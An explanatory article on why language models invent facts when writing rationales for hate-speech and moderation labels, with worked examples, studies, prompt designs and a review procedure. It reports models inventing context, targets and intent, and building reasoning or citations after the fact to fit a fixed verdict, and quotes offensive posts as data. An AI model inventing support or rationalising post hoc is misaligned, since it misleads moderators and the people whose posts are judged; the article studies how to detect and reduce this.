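# Invented facts in model-written explanations of content labels: causes, review and filtering

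## What these explanations are and what counts as an invented fact

Social media companies and researchers sort posts into categories such as hateful, offensive, harmful or acceptable. A post's content label is the category it receives under a policy or an annotation scheme. In most research datasets, people assign the labels and often also record the group a post attacks or a few words on what it means. These records are called human annotations. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now write longer free-text explanations, called rationales, of why a post has its label.

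Most rationales read well, but some contain statements about the post, its author or the events around it that neither the post nor anything else given to the model supports. These are invented facts, which much of the literature calls hallucinations.

Many rationales are written to train smaller models. For *HateCOT*, Nghiem and Daumé (2024) merged eight hate-speech datasets, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo write explanations for a corpus of just over 52,000 samples, and trained open models such as Llama on the result. The human annotations were too brief to serve as explanations. One read only "Targeting people based on Race". GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a paragraph for each post from its text, its label, the label definitions and any existing annotation. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Faithfulness in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, observe that most work of this kind uses explanations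 to improve classification and does little to evaluate the explanations themselves.

Moderators can also read a rationale before they decide. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, described a case where a model's reasoning changed his mind about a moderation decision (Tech Policy Press, *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI*). Guard models, which judge whether content breaks a safety policy, increasingly produce a rationale with each verdict. A platform can show the rationale to the person whose post it flagged. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, built a system for this in English, French and Greek, because people who get a removal or a label without a reason can't interpret or contest it. Invented facts are probably least acceptable in this last use, because the reader wrote the post and knows what was in it.

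### Free text and highlighted words

The word "rationale" has an older meaning in this field. For *HateXplain* (2020), a dataset of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, annotators highlighted the words that supported their label, and these highlights were the rationales. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) describes each highlight as a row of ones and zeros, one for each word or word fragment of the post. A highlight cannot add a fact because it only marks positions in the post. A model that proposes highlights may still return words that are not in the post, but these can be found by checking the post. *REMEDy* (Piano, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to pre-annotate requests to chatbots and automatically filtered out such spans before people reviewed the rest.

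Highlights can still mislead by which words they pick out. Someone who asks "How do I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a computer program, but highlighting only "kill" makes the question look violent. Piano and colleagues therefore told annotators to mark whole expressions according to their meaning in context. People also disagree about which words matter. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports agreement scores of 0.49 for the highlights in HateXplain and 0.62 for those in a Portuguese dataset that two experts annotated, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

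The bigger limitation of highlighting is that much hostility does not sit in any particular word. Mothilal and colleagues make this point about texts whose toxicity no single highlighted fragment can capture. A stereotype that a post only implies has to be put into a sentence before anyone can discuss it. Free text lets a model write that sentence, but it does not restrict what else the model can write.

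### Support, not truth

An invented fact is a statement in a rationale that the model presents as true of the post or its context, but that nothing in the model's input supports. The statement counts as invented even if it happens to be true.

The definition comes from research on automatic summaries. *FaithBench* (2024) distinguishes two uses of "hallucination", one for text that world knowledge does not support and one for text that does not adhere to its input. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless is a hallucination in the second sense, even though it is correct. Maynez and colleagues had already noted in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) that "Hallucinations are not necessarily erroneous". Their annotators checked unsupported summaries against Wikipedia and Google Search, and found that 7.8% of all summaries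 from one model were factual but unfaithful to the source. *Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021) created a separate category for names and other entities that a reader cannot infer from the source but that are correct according to world knowledge.

This definition is more practical for content labels because a reviewer needs only the material itself to check whether it supports a claim. Posts in research datasets usually come without their thread, date or author, and often with the usernames masked. A reviewer can't find out what the writer of such a post was reacting to, so a test of truth would leave many claims undecidable.

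Deciding whether a fact is invented requires someone to declare what the source material is. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that a statement counts as a hallucination only relative to a reference chosen as authoritative. For a rationale, the reference is the post, including any image, plus whatever else the prompt contained, such as a thread, the policy, the label or the human annotation. The same sentence can therefore be invented under one prompt and supported under another. A rationale that repeats an annotator's mistake from the prompt is wrong but contains no invented fact, because the mistake was already in the material.

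Invented facts differ in what they are about.

**Invented content** is something the post does not contain. In one HateCOT post, the writer complains that many women think they are more attractive than they are. Annotators had noted that the post implied women are stuck up. GPT-3.5-Turbo added the suggestion that women "only date attractive men", which is in neither the post nor the note. Images give models more opportunities to invent content. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a meme that presents bleach as a medicine against a virus. A model mistook the bleach bottle for "cough drops" and judged the meme harmless.

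**Invented context** is a made-up claim about the circumstances of a post, such as who wrote it or what event it refers to. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) collected explanations of 100 tweets from GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020. GPT-3 described one tweet, whose author wanted somebody to ban Nazis, as a comment on a recent controversy at Twitter.

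**Invented intent or target** is a made-up claim about what or whom the author meant. One tweet in the same study asks what else one can expect from a "jihadi terrorist country". Its explanation is that the tweet mocks Pakistan, although the tweet names no country. The researchers had used this explanation as a sample answer in their prompt, and they had chosen the samples partly for soundness. Another tweet consists of the words "so did the nazis" and is evidently a reply to something now missing. GPT-3's explanation was that it trivialises the Holocaust.

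This last kind overlaps with what Wang, Zhao and colleagues call safety attribution hallucination, or more simply an attribution error: a wrong account of whom a post targets, what its author intends or why it is harmful, drawn from content that the model has described correctly. To isolate such errors, they told a judging model to accept every visual fact in a rationale and check only whether the conclusion about harm followed. An explanation can contain this kind of error even when the label is right. One racist post in HateCOT, whose author talks of being able to beat people up, is correctly labelled "Hate", but GPT-3.5-Turbo's explanation cited a "call for physical harm" and an intention to incite violence. The post is menacing, but it doesn't call on others to act. Some attribution errors involve no invention, as when a model overlooks a veiled insult and so misreads the post without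 adding anything to it.

### Decoding a word and naming an event

A strict ban on outside knowledge would rule out good explanations along with bad ones. For example, explaining a slur requires knowing what the word means, and the post doesn't define it.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, worked out a boundary for summaries that carries over well. They treat knowledge of the language, including what words mean and how people use them, as part of every document. Only knowledge beyond that counts as external. Write *D* for the document, *E* for external knowledge and *s* for a sentence in the summary. Their main classes are then:

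- **Supported**: *D* logically implies *s*. The support is explicit if every event, relation or state in *s* has an equivalent in *D*, and implicit otherwise.
- **Dependent on outside knowledge**: *D* alone does not imply *s*, but *D* and *E* together do.
- **Fabricated**: *D* and *E* together do not imply *s*, and *D* does not contradict it.
- **Contradicting**: *D* implies that *s* is false.

In their example of dependence on outside knowledge, an article mentions that Jack Nicklaus was the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and a summary describes this as a victory at the Masters Tournament. Readers who know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket would see a paraphrase, while others would see an added fact. Annotators who chose this label had to cite a reliable web page. On average across the models, about 9% of the sentences in the benchmark fell into this class.

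By this standard, the meaning of a slur is knowledge of the language, so a rationale may use it freely, but it must still use the right meaning. The Greek word *αδελφή* can mean a sister or a nun, and it is also a slur against gay men. For such words, Liartis and colleagues gave the model dictionary descriptions covering both the innocent and the offensive senses, from vocabularies with 3,904 English, 1,644 French and 288 Greek entries. The model then takes the possible meanings from a description that a reviewer can look up, and only the choice of sense depends on the post.

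Coded phrases are harder because their meaning may be known in one community but not outside it. Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write background notes on tweets and gave each note to a separate classifier along with its tweet. One Twitter user warned what "becoming a groyper" does to a person's life. Groypers are a far-right movement in the United States, and the note associated them with hateful ideologies. The classifier then flagged the warning as hateful. Explaining the word was legitimate, but it was an error to infer from groypers' beliefs that this user was being hateful.

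One way to test a claim is to ask what evidence could settle it. A dictionary or a reference work on extremist slang can settle a claim about what a word means, because the claim holds wherever people use the word in that sense. A claim that a post refers to some event is about that post alone. External knowledge can show that the event happened, but rarely that the author had it in mind. Showing that requires a date, a link, the thread, or a detail in the post that fits nothing else. If such evidence exists, the reviewer should ask for a source; otherwise, the claim is invented context.

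### The tweet about banning Nazis

The full tweet, labelled non-hateful, asks someone to "maybe ban the nazis" before they "worry about me tweeting something for the thousandth time". Wang, Hee and colleagues showed GPT-3 four sample answers, then gave it the tweet and asked for the tweet's context. GPT-3 wrote that the tweet was "in reference to the recent controversy surrounding Twitter's decision to ban certain users" over hateful and abusive speech, and that its author wanted Twitter to ban Nazis before worrying about people who keep tweeting the same thing.

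That answer divides into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be judged separately. In the table, "inferable" means that a careful reader could conclude the claim from the tweet, though the author does not state it.

| Claim in the rationale | Basis in the tweet | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The author wants Nazis banned before something else gets attention | The opening words | Supported |
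| The something else is repetitive tweeting | "for the thousandth time" | Supported |
| Twitter should do the banning | The author addresses only "u", but tweeting happens on Twitter and Twitter can ban users | Inferable |
| The complaint concerns people in general who repeat themselves | The author mentions only "me" | Unsupported |
| Twitter had decided to ban certain users for hateful and abusive speech | None | Unsupported |
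| A recent controversy surrounded that decision | None | Unsupported |
| The tweet refers to that controversy | None | Unsupported |

The third row is debatable. When GPT-3 was asked separately why the same tweet was not hateful, it wrote that "the government" should focus on banning Nazis. The tweet evidently does not make clear who "u" is, though Twitter is a much better guess. The fourth row is a small distortion that few reviewers would worry about. The last three rows are the invented context and make up the whole first sentence of the rationale.

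Three people rated the rationale on five-point scales, giving it average scores of 4.3 for fluency, 4.0 for informativeness and 3.7 for soundness. The informativeness score may be misleading, because the researchers defined informativeness as providing new information, such as background and additional context, and an invented controversy fits that definition. The example is also more elaborate than most. Answers to the context question averaged only 2.93 for informativeness on non-hateful tweets and 1.95 on hateful ones.

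GPT-3's claim may well be true. Twitter banned accounts for hateful conduct many times, the bans often caused a row, and the author may have been following one. But "recent controversy" would fit almost any month of the platform's later history, which is a reason to trust the claim less. The same sentence could have counted as supported if the prompt had included an earlier message in the thread about a wave of suspensions. The prompt included no such message, so the sentence is unsupported even if it is correct.

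### Whether a rationale reports the model's reasons

People who study explanations also ask whether an explanation reports what actually led the model to its answer. They call this faithfulness, but researchers who study summaries use the same word to mean that the source supports the summary. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish the first kind of faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case for a judge weighing a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because the judge would take the explanation for the model's reasoning.

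Whether the post supports a rationale is separate from whether the rationale reports why a model chose the label, and a rationale can pass one test while failing the other. Even if every claim in a HateCOT rationale checks out against the post, the rationale does not report a model's reason for the label, because people chose the label and GPT-3.5-Turbo only had to justify it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the harmless verdict on the bleach meme to the misread bottle. If they are right, that rationale fairly reported the model's reason, but the reason was an invented fact.

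The two tests also differ in how feasible they are. A reviewer can compare a claim with the post, but nobody can determine a model's reasons from its rationale alone. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that even the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before answering can leave out factors that shaped the answer. Researchers therefore use indirect measures, whose conclusions vary with the task and the model, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

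Mothilal and colleagues instead compared models' explanations with how a rational person would justify the same verdict under ideal conditions. They tested three Llama models and one Mistral model, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. The models gave plausible reasons when asked simply whether a text was toxic. But they often gave inconsistent or nonsensical answers when then asked whether those reasons were enough, or whether one of them alone would be enough.

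## Why models invent facts, and what the prompt can change

Four conditions make a model likely to invent facts when it explains a content label. It often receives the label before it has given any reason. The post is usually short and arrives without its thread. Any human annotation is a fragment. The model's training also rewards confident answers over admissions of ignorance. Changes to the prompt can ease all four, but how much they help is mostly unknown, because studies of rationales tend to count correct labels, not invented facts.

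### The label comes first

A model told to explain why a post is hateful has to find evidence for a label it did not choose. This does little harm if the label is right and the post is explicit. If the label is wrong or doubtful, the evidence may not exist, and the model can follow its instructions only by inventing evidence or misreading the post.

Dataset builders often deliberately give a model the label before it writes the explanation. GPT-3.5-Turbo was given the label when it wrote the HateCOT explanations. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, trained a guard model on rationales that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote with the correct verdict in its prompt, to keep the reasoning consistent with the label. Such reasoning may mislead readers because it may merely justify an answer fixed in advance, as *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026)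 warns.

A model can also invent facts to fit a label it has already given. In *HARE*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5-Turbo write rationales for posts from two hate-speech datasets, then trained smaller models to give a verdict followed by a rationale. Most of the published examples come from one of these smaller models, Google's Flan-T5-large. One test post is a joke about a grandfather whose last words were a foul-mouthed order to stop shaking his ladder. Annotators had labelled it not offensive. The model called it offensive, so its explanation had to name a target, and it said the words were disrespectful to the grandfather, although he is the one who speaks them. In another post, the author boasts of having had few women before becoming a white nationalist. One version of the model gave belief in white superiority as the reason for the author's *lack* of women, the reverse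 of the boast.

Flan-T5-large is small and old, but much larger models also reason backwards from an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested 15 frontier models of the time and found that they often built their reasoning to fit an answer that the form of the question had biased them towards. One model answered No to both questions in a pair and changed its arguments to justify each No. Differences in which facts a model recalls could produce a similar pattern. The paper gives several reasons for preferring the explanation based on bias, though it does not trace the mechanism inside the models.

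The obvious change is to leave the label out of the prompt. One of the two HARE prompts does this by asking the model to decide whether the post is offensive and explain why, step by step. A second request then asks for a verdict based on the post and the rationale, and Yang and colleagues trained on the rationale only if that verdict matched the human label. Because the model can reach a different verdict, a post whose label it can't defend goes without a rationale instead of getting a forced one. This fits the link Liartis and colleagues report between misclassified posts and incorrect details.

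However, a model can give invented reasons for the right verdict, so a matching label is not evidence that the reasons are true. A model asked for its reasons before its verdict may also have settled on the verdict first, as the paired questions show. Where the label has to be in the prompt, for instance because a moderator has already decided, the prompt can add that the label may be wrong and ask the model to report when the post does not support it.

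### The thread is missing

Many posts are replies, and a reply can be nearly impossible to understand on its own. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared how people and models labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Both judged each post without seeing its thread or linked pages. The researchers name this as a limitation, particularly for the label "rude", which may depend on the conversation.

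If the prompt then asks for context, a model has nothing to read and can only guess. GPT-3 produced its Twitter controversy in answer to such a question. Newer models behave similarly with abbreviations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that when ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek were asked what "PGGB" stands for, each gave a different wrong expansion, and none asked where the letters came from.

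The HARE examples include a close parallel. One post consists of number sequences, the letters "BG" and "MK", and a remark about errors and averages. The trained model explained that it "mentions a specific game, BG", but nothing in the post is about a game. The verdict, "not offensive", was correct, and Yang and colleagues list the example as a success. Another post attaches a racist comment to a headline about strikers attending a funeral and calls the strikers "reds". The model explained "reds" as a derogatory term for black people, but here the word almost certainly means left-wingers, since the author contrasts the strikers with the black people the comment attacks. Yang and colleagues list this example as a success too, because the post is racist and the model flagged it.

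The simpler of two changes to the prompt is to stop asking for context when the prompt contains none, and to ask instead what the words of the post assert. This removes a request that the model would otherwise meet by inventing facts, but it makes the explanation less detailed.

The other change is to supply missing context, such as the thread or a glossary of slurs and coded terms. A glossary should help most with obscure terms. *PhantomBench* (2026) summarises a well-established finding that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their training data, and a phrase used by only one online community is almost always rare. But a glossary explains only what a word can mean. Brook and Markov's classifier had a fair description of groypers and still flagged a user who was warning others about them.

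A thread can show what a reply refers to, which a glossary can't. But it also contains other people's statements, and a model may attribute one of them to the person who wrote the post. The thread often can't be recovered for older datasets. Majumdar and colleagues regard collecting such context and presenting it to a model as an open problem even on a live platform.

### The annotation is a fragment

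One of the datasets behind HARE is the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), in which annotators recorded the group a post targets and a short statement of what it implies. For the joke "How dark is my humour? It picks cotton", the implied statement is "black folks are slaves". To connect the two, a reader has to know that "dark" also describes skin and that enslaved African Americans picked cotton. The annotator left out both steps because they were obvious. Yang and colleagues call such omissions reasoning gaps, and HARE was designed to fill them.

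A model fills a gap by adding material that is in neither the post nor the annotation. In the cotton joke, the added material is common knowledge. GPT-3.5-Turbo, explaining a post about Bill Cosby, added his conviction for sexual assault, which Yang and colleagues praise as helpful background. A jury convicted Cosby in 2018, but Pennsylvania's highest court overturned the conviction in 2021, two years before HARE appeared, so the background was already out of date.

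The smaller model also learned to add background, but it had much less knowledge to draw on. One post misspells the name of the philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche and uses him to introduce a racist claim about black Americans. One version of the model placed him in the American Revolution, and another gave him a role in the Holocaust. Both are impossible, since he lived from 1844 to 1900. A second post is a joke that likens women to cigars arriving from Cuba "in a burlap sack". The annotators' notes are statements such as "girls are property". The model connected the sack with the notes by calling it a clear reference to "the sex trafficking scandal that occurred in the United States". It named no specific scandal, but Yang and colleagues credit it with understanding the sack's historical context.

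Flan-T5-large produced these inventions, not GPT-3.5-Turbo, so they are weak evidence of how the prompts affected the larger model. They do show that an explanation can improve a classifier without being true. On SBIC, Flan-T5-large reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 82.8 when trained on labels alone, 83.7 with the human fragments added, and 86.2 with rationales from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

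The second HARE prompt gives the model the post and its annotation (the target group and the implied statement), and asks for a brief account of how the post targets the group and leads to the statement. The model no longer has to guess whom the post attacks. Results were about the same as without the annotation on SBIC (85.6) and better on the other dataset, Implicit Hate (76.7 against 74.6). GPT-4 also judged explanations from this version closer to the human annotations than those of a model trained on the fragments directly. None of these measures counts invented facts, and the burlap-sack scandal came from the version trained with annotations.

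Including an annotation in the prompt also fixes the conclusion, much as including a label does. In one SBIC joke, so many white people own pets because they can't own people anymore. The annotators' notes include "black people should be slaves". Without the notes, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote that the joke perpetuates a stereotype about white people and makes light of slavery. A reviewer could reasonably prefer the model's reading. If the prompt had included the notes, the model would have had to explain how the joke leads to a statement it hardly supports.

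In *TARGE*, Hashir et al. (2025) used annotations to correct the model after it had answered. They asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, to pick out the telling words in HateXplain posts, compared its choices with the human highlights, and prompted it again whenever the similarity was too low. Average overlap rose from 90.5% to 94.85%, though some of that gain follows from the design, since the model is prompted again until its scores pass. Low similarity is also an imperfect sign of invention, because a word can be in the post without any annotator having highlighted it. Hashir et al. acknowledge that new posts have no human highlights to compare with.

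### Training rewards a confident guess

Better inputs would matter less if models readily admitted what they did not know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and evaluation both discourage them from doing so. The 2026 *Nature* version presents the argument in two parts.

The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a large body of text. Suppose every text is either valid or an error, and consider the task of telling the two apart in a half-and-half mixture. Kalai and colleagues prove that generating valid text is at least as hard, in this sense:

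error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here *V* is the set of valid texts, *E* is the set of plausible errors, and *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities are from the data. The last two terms are small when the model is well calibrated and plausible errors far outnumber valid texts. A model makes few spelling errors because spelling follows patterns, which it can learn to use to tell valid from invalid. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

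The event behind a particular post is more like a person's birthday than the spelling of a word, because a model can't reliably infer it from patterns in text. Many events could have prompted the tweet about banning Nazis, and the wording doesn't show which one did. However, the theorem is about models that have just finished pretraining, and later training reduces such errors.

Invented facts persist partly because most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice test on which a blank guarantees a zero. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three-quarters of its answers wrong and still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far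 fewer errors. Human ratings can add to this incentive. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), reward models, which score answers during training, learn a preference for confident and fluent answers from human ratings.

Researchers reward elaboration in rationales as well. Yang and colleagues compared explanations by having GPT-4 score them from 1 to 10 for accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They used 50 posts that every version had classified correctly, and no people rated the explanations. They mention GPT-4's preference for longer text as a possible problem. A made-up scandal adds detail, so a grader that does not check it may well score the explanation higher.

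Developers can counter this in training, for example with a reward for grounded statements. Someone who only writes prompts can allow the answer "cannot tell" and state the penalty for a mistake. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in benchmarks. If a correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −*L*, a model that is right with probability *p* can expect to score *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* by answering. Answering therefore beats abstaining only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. In a rationale, the "cannot tell" option has to apply to each claim separately, so that the model can use it for the event and still explain the insult.

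This gives the model an acceptable way to leave a gap, but it works only if the model detects the gap. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that models systematically overestimate how likely they are to be right, and a model that assigns high confidence to an invented controversy is unlikely to abstain. Abstaining also removes some correct statements. Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. These were trivia questions with one right answer each, so the size of the effect may be quite different for explanations of posts.

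### What an exact quotation secures

A prompt can require the model to quote the words it relies on from the post and the rule it applies from the policy. A program can then check each quote by standardizing spacing and quotation marks and searching the source for the same text, which requires no interpretation. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) found that the strongest models of the time could generally quote evidence reliably from a document. The exception was one dataset, whose documents may have been too long. Length is rarely a concern with posts, but images are a bigger one, since a program can match a meme's caption only after transcribing it and can't match a pictured object, such as a bleach bottle, at all.

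A string match cannot check whether a quotation supports the conclusion drawn from it. Whether "so did the nazis" trivialises the Holocaust depends on what the author was replying to, and the quoted words are the same either way. GPT-3 could have quoted that tweet in full, passed the string match and drawn the same unsupported conclusion. A person or another model has to judge whether the inference holds, and either can be wrong.

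In the Bluesky study, after a model had labelled a post, Majumdar and colleagues sent a second request for a two- to three-sentence explanation and a list of "exact verbatim excerpts" from the policy. The explanation had to begin with the element of the post that triggered the decision and then state the rule it violated. If the model had labelled the post acceptable, the explanation had to describe the content and quote the text that allowed it. The request kept explanations short by excluding the model's reasoning and any alternatives it had considered, but it came after the verdict and gave no option for marking the post as unclear.

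The researchers analysed the answers for 1,000 posts that Bluesky's moderation service had already labelled. Of the policy's 177 rules, Google's Gemma 4 never cited 50.3%, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%, and neither model cited 40.1%. The two models cited the rules with similar frequency when they gave a post the same label (rank correlation 0.82), but less so when they disagreed (0.58). The citations therefore vary with the label, which could happen if the rules guided the decision, but also if the models chose a label first and then found a rule to fit it.

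Real quotations from a policy can support opposite verdicts. One Bluesky user wrote that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie. Gemma 4 labelled this a threat and quoted the rule against promoting violence, while Qwen 3.5 found it acceptable and quoted the allowance for "vigorous debate". Neither verdict depended on an invented fact about the post. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in such cases and which had the better policy support. Their agreement was only fair (Cohen's kappa of 0.27 and 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The analysis covered how the models used the policy and does not report how often their explanations misdescribed posts.

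Another example shows why the match should be exact. Qwen 3.5 judged a string of insults against a politician acceptable, and the paper prints its quotation of a rule that allows crude language used as exaggeration or a figure of speech. The full rule allows such language only if it is "not directed as an attack against a specific person or group", but the printed quotation lacks that condition, which counts against the verdict. The researchers may have shortened the quotation to fit a table. If the model left the words out, an exact string match would have failed and exposed the omission.

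A model may give a complete and relevant quotation without having based its answer on it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) tested Command R+, a model that answers questions from retrieved documents and cites them. The researchers took a statement from one of its answers, added it to other documents, some of them chosen at random, and checked whether the model would then cite those documents. They took citations of the random documents as a sign that the model had produced its answer first and found support for it afterwards, and they suspect that this is common. This may not matter much in a notice to a user if the quotation supports the decision, but it matters to anyone who reads the rationale as a record of how the model decided.

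### Fixed stages instead of free-form reasoning

Some guard models write long, unconstrained reasoning before their verdict. Li and colleagues argue that this makes the models slow, because much of the reasoning has no bearing on the verdict. They also argue that these models tend to apply the policy superficially and rely on general ideas of what is unsafe learned in training.

Two experiments support the second point. The first deleted only the rule that each unsafe sample broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%. In the other cases it still called the sample unsafe, so any explanation it gave would have had to rest on something other than the policy. The second experiment shuffled the order of the rules,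 which should not affect the verdicts. DynaGuard-8B lost 7.4 points of accuracy, and GuardReasoner-3B, which is trained to reason at length, gave consistent verdicts only 65.7% of the time.

Reasoning helped Qwen3-4B in both experiments, however. The results are better evidence against some specialised guard models than against free-form reasoning as such.

As a replacement, Li and colleagues propose three stages. The model first works out the intent behind the text, then picks out the few rules that might apply and assesses each, and finally gives a verdict that lists the violated rules by number, such as "unsafe, policy 3". Their own model, LPG-4B, carries out the first two stages in ten internal vectors instead of words, and prints only the verdict. It averaged 84.5% accuracy on two policy benchmarks, against 71.1% for Qwen3-4B with written reasoning, and was about 11 times faster. The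 main ablations vary the training objectives and the number of vectors, so they do not show how much the fixed stages contributed. LPG-4B also avoids invented facts by printing no statement about the content, so a moderator can look up rule 3 but does not learn which words broke it.

Dividing a written rationale into fixed stages leaves no open-ended place for background and makes a missing step easy to see. It can also cause new inventions, because a model tends to fill every field. The HARE version trained with annotations had learned from rationales that name a target group. For the post about becoming a white nationalist, which mentions no other group, it listed four minorities in the wording of an annotation and added that the author wanted them excluded. An intent stage carries the same risk. Li and colleagues included one to catch chatbot requests that hide a harmful aim behind role-play,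 but a two-line post often gives no clue to its author's aim. Each field therefore needs to allow "cannot tell" as an answer.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a question-answering prompt that combines several of these restrictions. The model must copy a short exact span as its answer, explain it in one to three sentences, use only the supplied context, and answer "NA" if the context does not settle the question.

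### Illustration: one post, two prompts

The post, the prompts and the answers below are made up for illustration. An annotator has labelled this post hateful and left no note, and the thread is missing:

> Funny how the bins on our street only started overflowing when they moved into number 40.

The loose prompt is:

> This post is hateful. Explain why in a short paragraph and give the relevant context.

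A model might answer that the post refers to asylum seekers recently housed at number 40, and that its author blames them for the rubbish, plays on a stereotype of migrants as dirty, and hopes to turn the neighbours against them.

The tight prompt adds a policy rule, "Do not demean people because of their ethnicity, religion or nationality", and continues:

> Use only the post and the rule. The label "hateful" may be wrong. (1) Quote the relevant words from the post exactly. (2) Say in one sentence what they assert. (3) Name the target group, or write "cannot tell". (4) Quote the part of the rule that applies and say whether the post breaks it, or write "cannot tell". Do not mention events, or the author's identity or aims, unless the post states them.

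| Claim in the loose answer | Under the tight prompt | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum seekers recently moved into number 40 | Ruled out | Invented context: the post mentions only "they" |
| The author blames the newcomers for the overflowing bins | Allowed | A fair reading of "only started overflowing when they moved" |
| The post plays on a stereotype of migrants as dirty | Ruled out | Invented target: nothing identifies the newcomers as migrants |
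| The author hopes to turn the neighbours against them | Ruled out | Invented intent: the author states no aim |

A model that follows the tight prompt would quote the sentence, write that the author blames the newcomers, and answer "cannot tell" for both the target and the rule. That answer does not justify the label, but a reviewer can infer from it that the annotator either knew something the post does not show or made a mistake. If the annotator had noted "target: immigrants", the model could name immigrants and discuss the stereotype, but naming "asylum seekers" would still go beyond the material.

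The tight prompt forbids the three claims, but a model could still make them. For example, it could copy "moved into number 40" correctly and then say that the words refer to housing asylum seekers. A string match would pass the quotation and miss the invented fact in the next sentence.

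## Reviewing explanations by hand

To find the invented facts that a string match misses, a reviewer needs the post, the rationale and a copy of everything else the prompt contained, and can then work in this order:

1. Read the post without the rationale, and write one line on what it asserts and about whom.
2. Split the rationale into atomic claims.
3. Mark each claim as supported, inferable, unsupported or contradicted, and copy out the words that support it.
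4. Cross out the claims that fail, and judge whether the rest leads to the label.
5. Record the type of each error.
6. Send doubtful claims to a second reviewer.

Here is a fictional case. An annotator has labelled this post hateful and noted "target: immigrants":

> Third bakery gone from our high street this year. Thanks, diversity.

The rationale reads:

> The author sarcastically thanks diversity for the loss of a third bakery in Bradford and blames immigrants for it. The post aims to drive immigrants out of the town.

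| Claim | Mark | Basis | Error type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The high street has lost a third bakery | Supported | "Third bakery gone" | |
| The thanks are sarcastic | Inferable | They follow bad news | |
| The author blames immigrants | Supported | "Thanks, diversity" and the annotator's note | |
| The high street is in Bradford | Unsupported | None | Invented context |
| The author wants to drive immigrants out | Unsupported | None | Invented intent |

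Without the last two claims, the rationale still describes a post that blames immigrants for a town's decline. A reviewer could therefore accept the reasoning for the "hateful" label and object only to the invented facts. If the annotator had left no note, the third claim would go to a second reviewer, because "diversity" could refer to several groups.

### Reading the post first

People tend to adopt a model's suggestions once they have seen them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. A majority of the five workers on each excerpt chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested tags when they could not see the suggestions, and 81–87% when they could. With suggestions, workers felt more confident but took longer, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt instead of 54, though they also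 had an extra question to answer.

The participants were crowdworkers choosing themes, and trained moderators checking facts may be harder to sway. But a fluent rationale is more persuasive than a list of tags, and a reviewer who reads the rationale first may then read the post only to confirm it.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested whether reading the material first helps, which *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* did not. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays. Eleven saw an AI system's findings immediately, while eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. When the system flagged a finding, the first group agreed with it in 71% of cases and the second group in 65%. The effect was modest and the groups were small, but the extra step did not measurably slow the radiologists down (189 seconds per image on average, against 191), although individual times varied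 a lot.

A drawback of recording a judgement first is that reviewers may be reluctant to change it. Eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional judgements after seeing a system's findings. A reviewer who misses a coded insult on first reading may be just as reluctant to reconsider, so the form should let reviewers revise what they first wrote and keep the original beside the revision.

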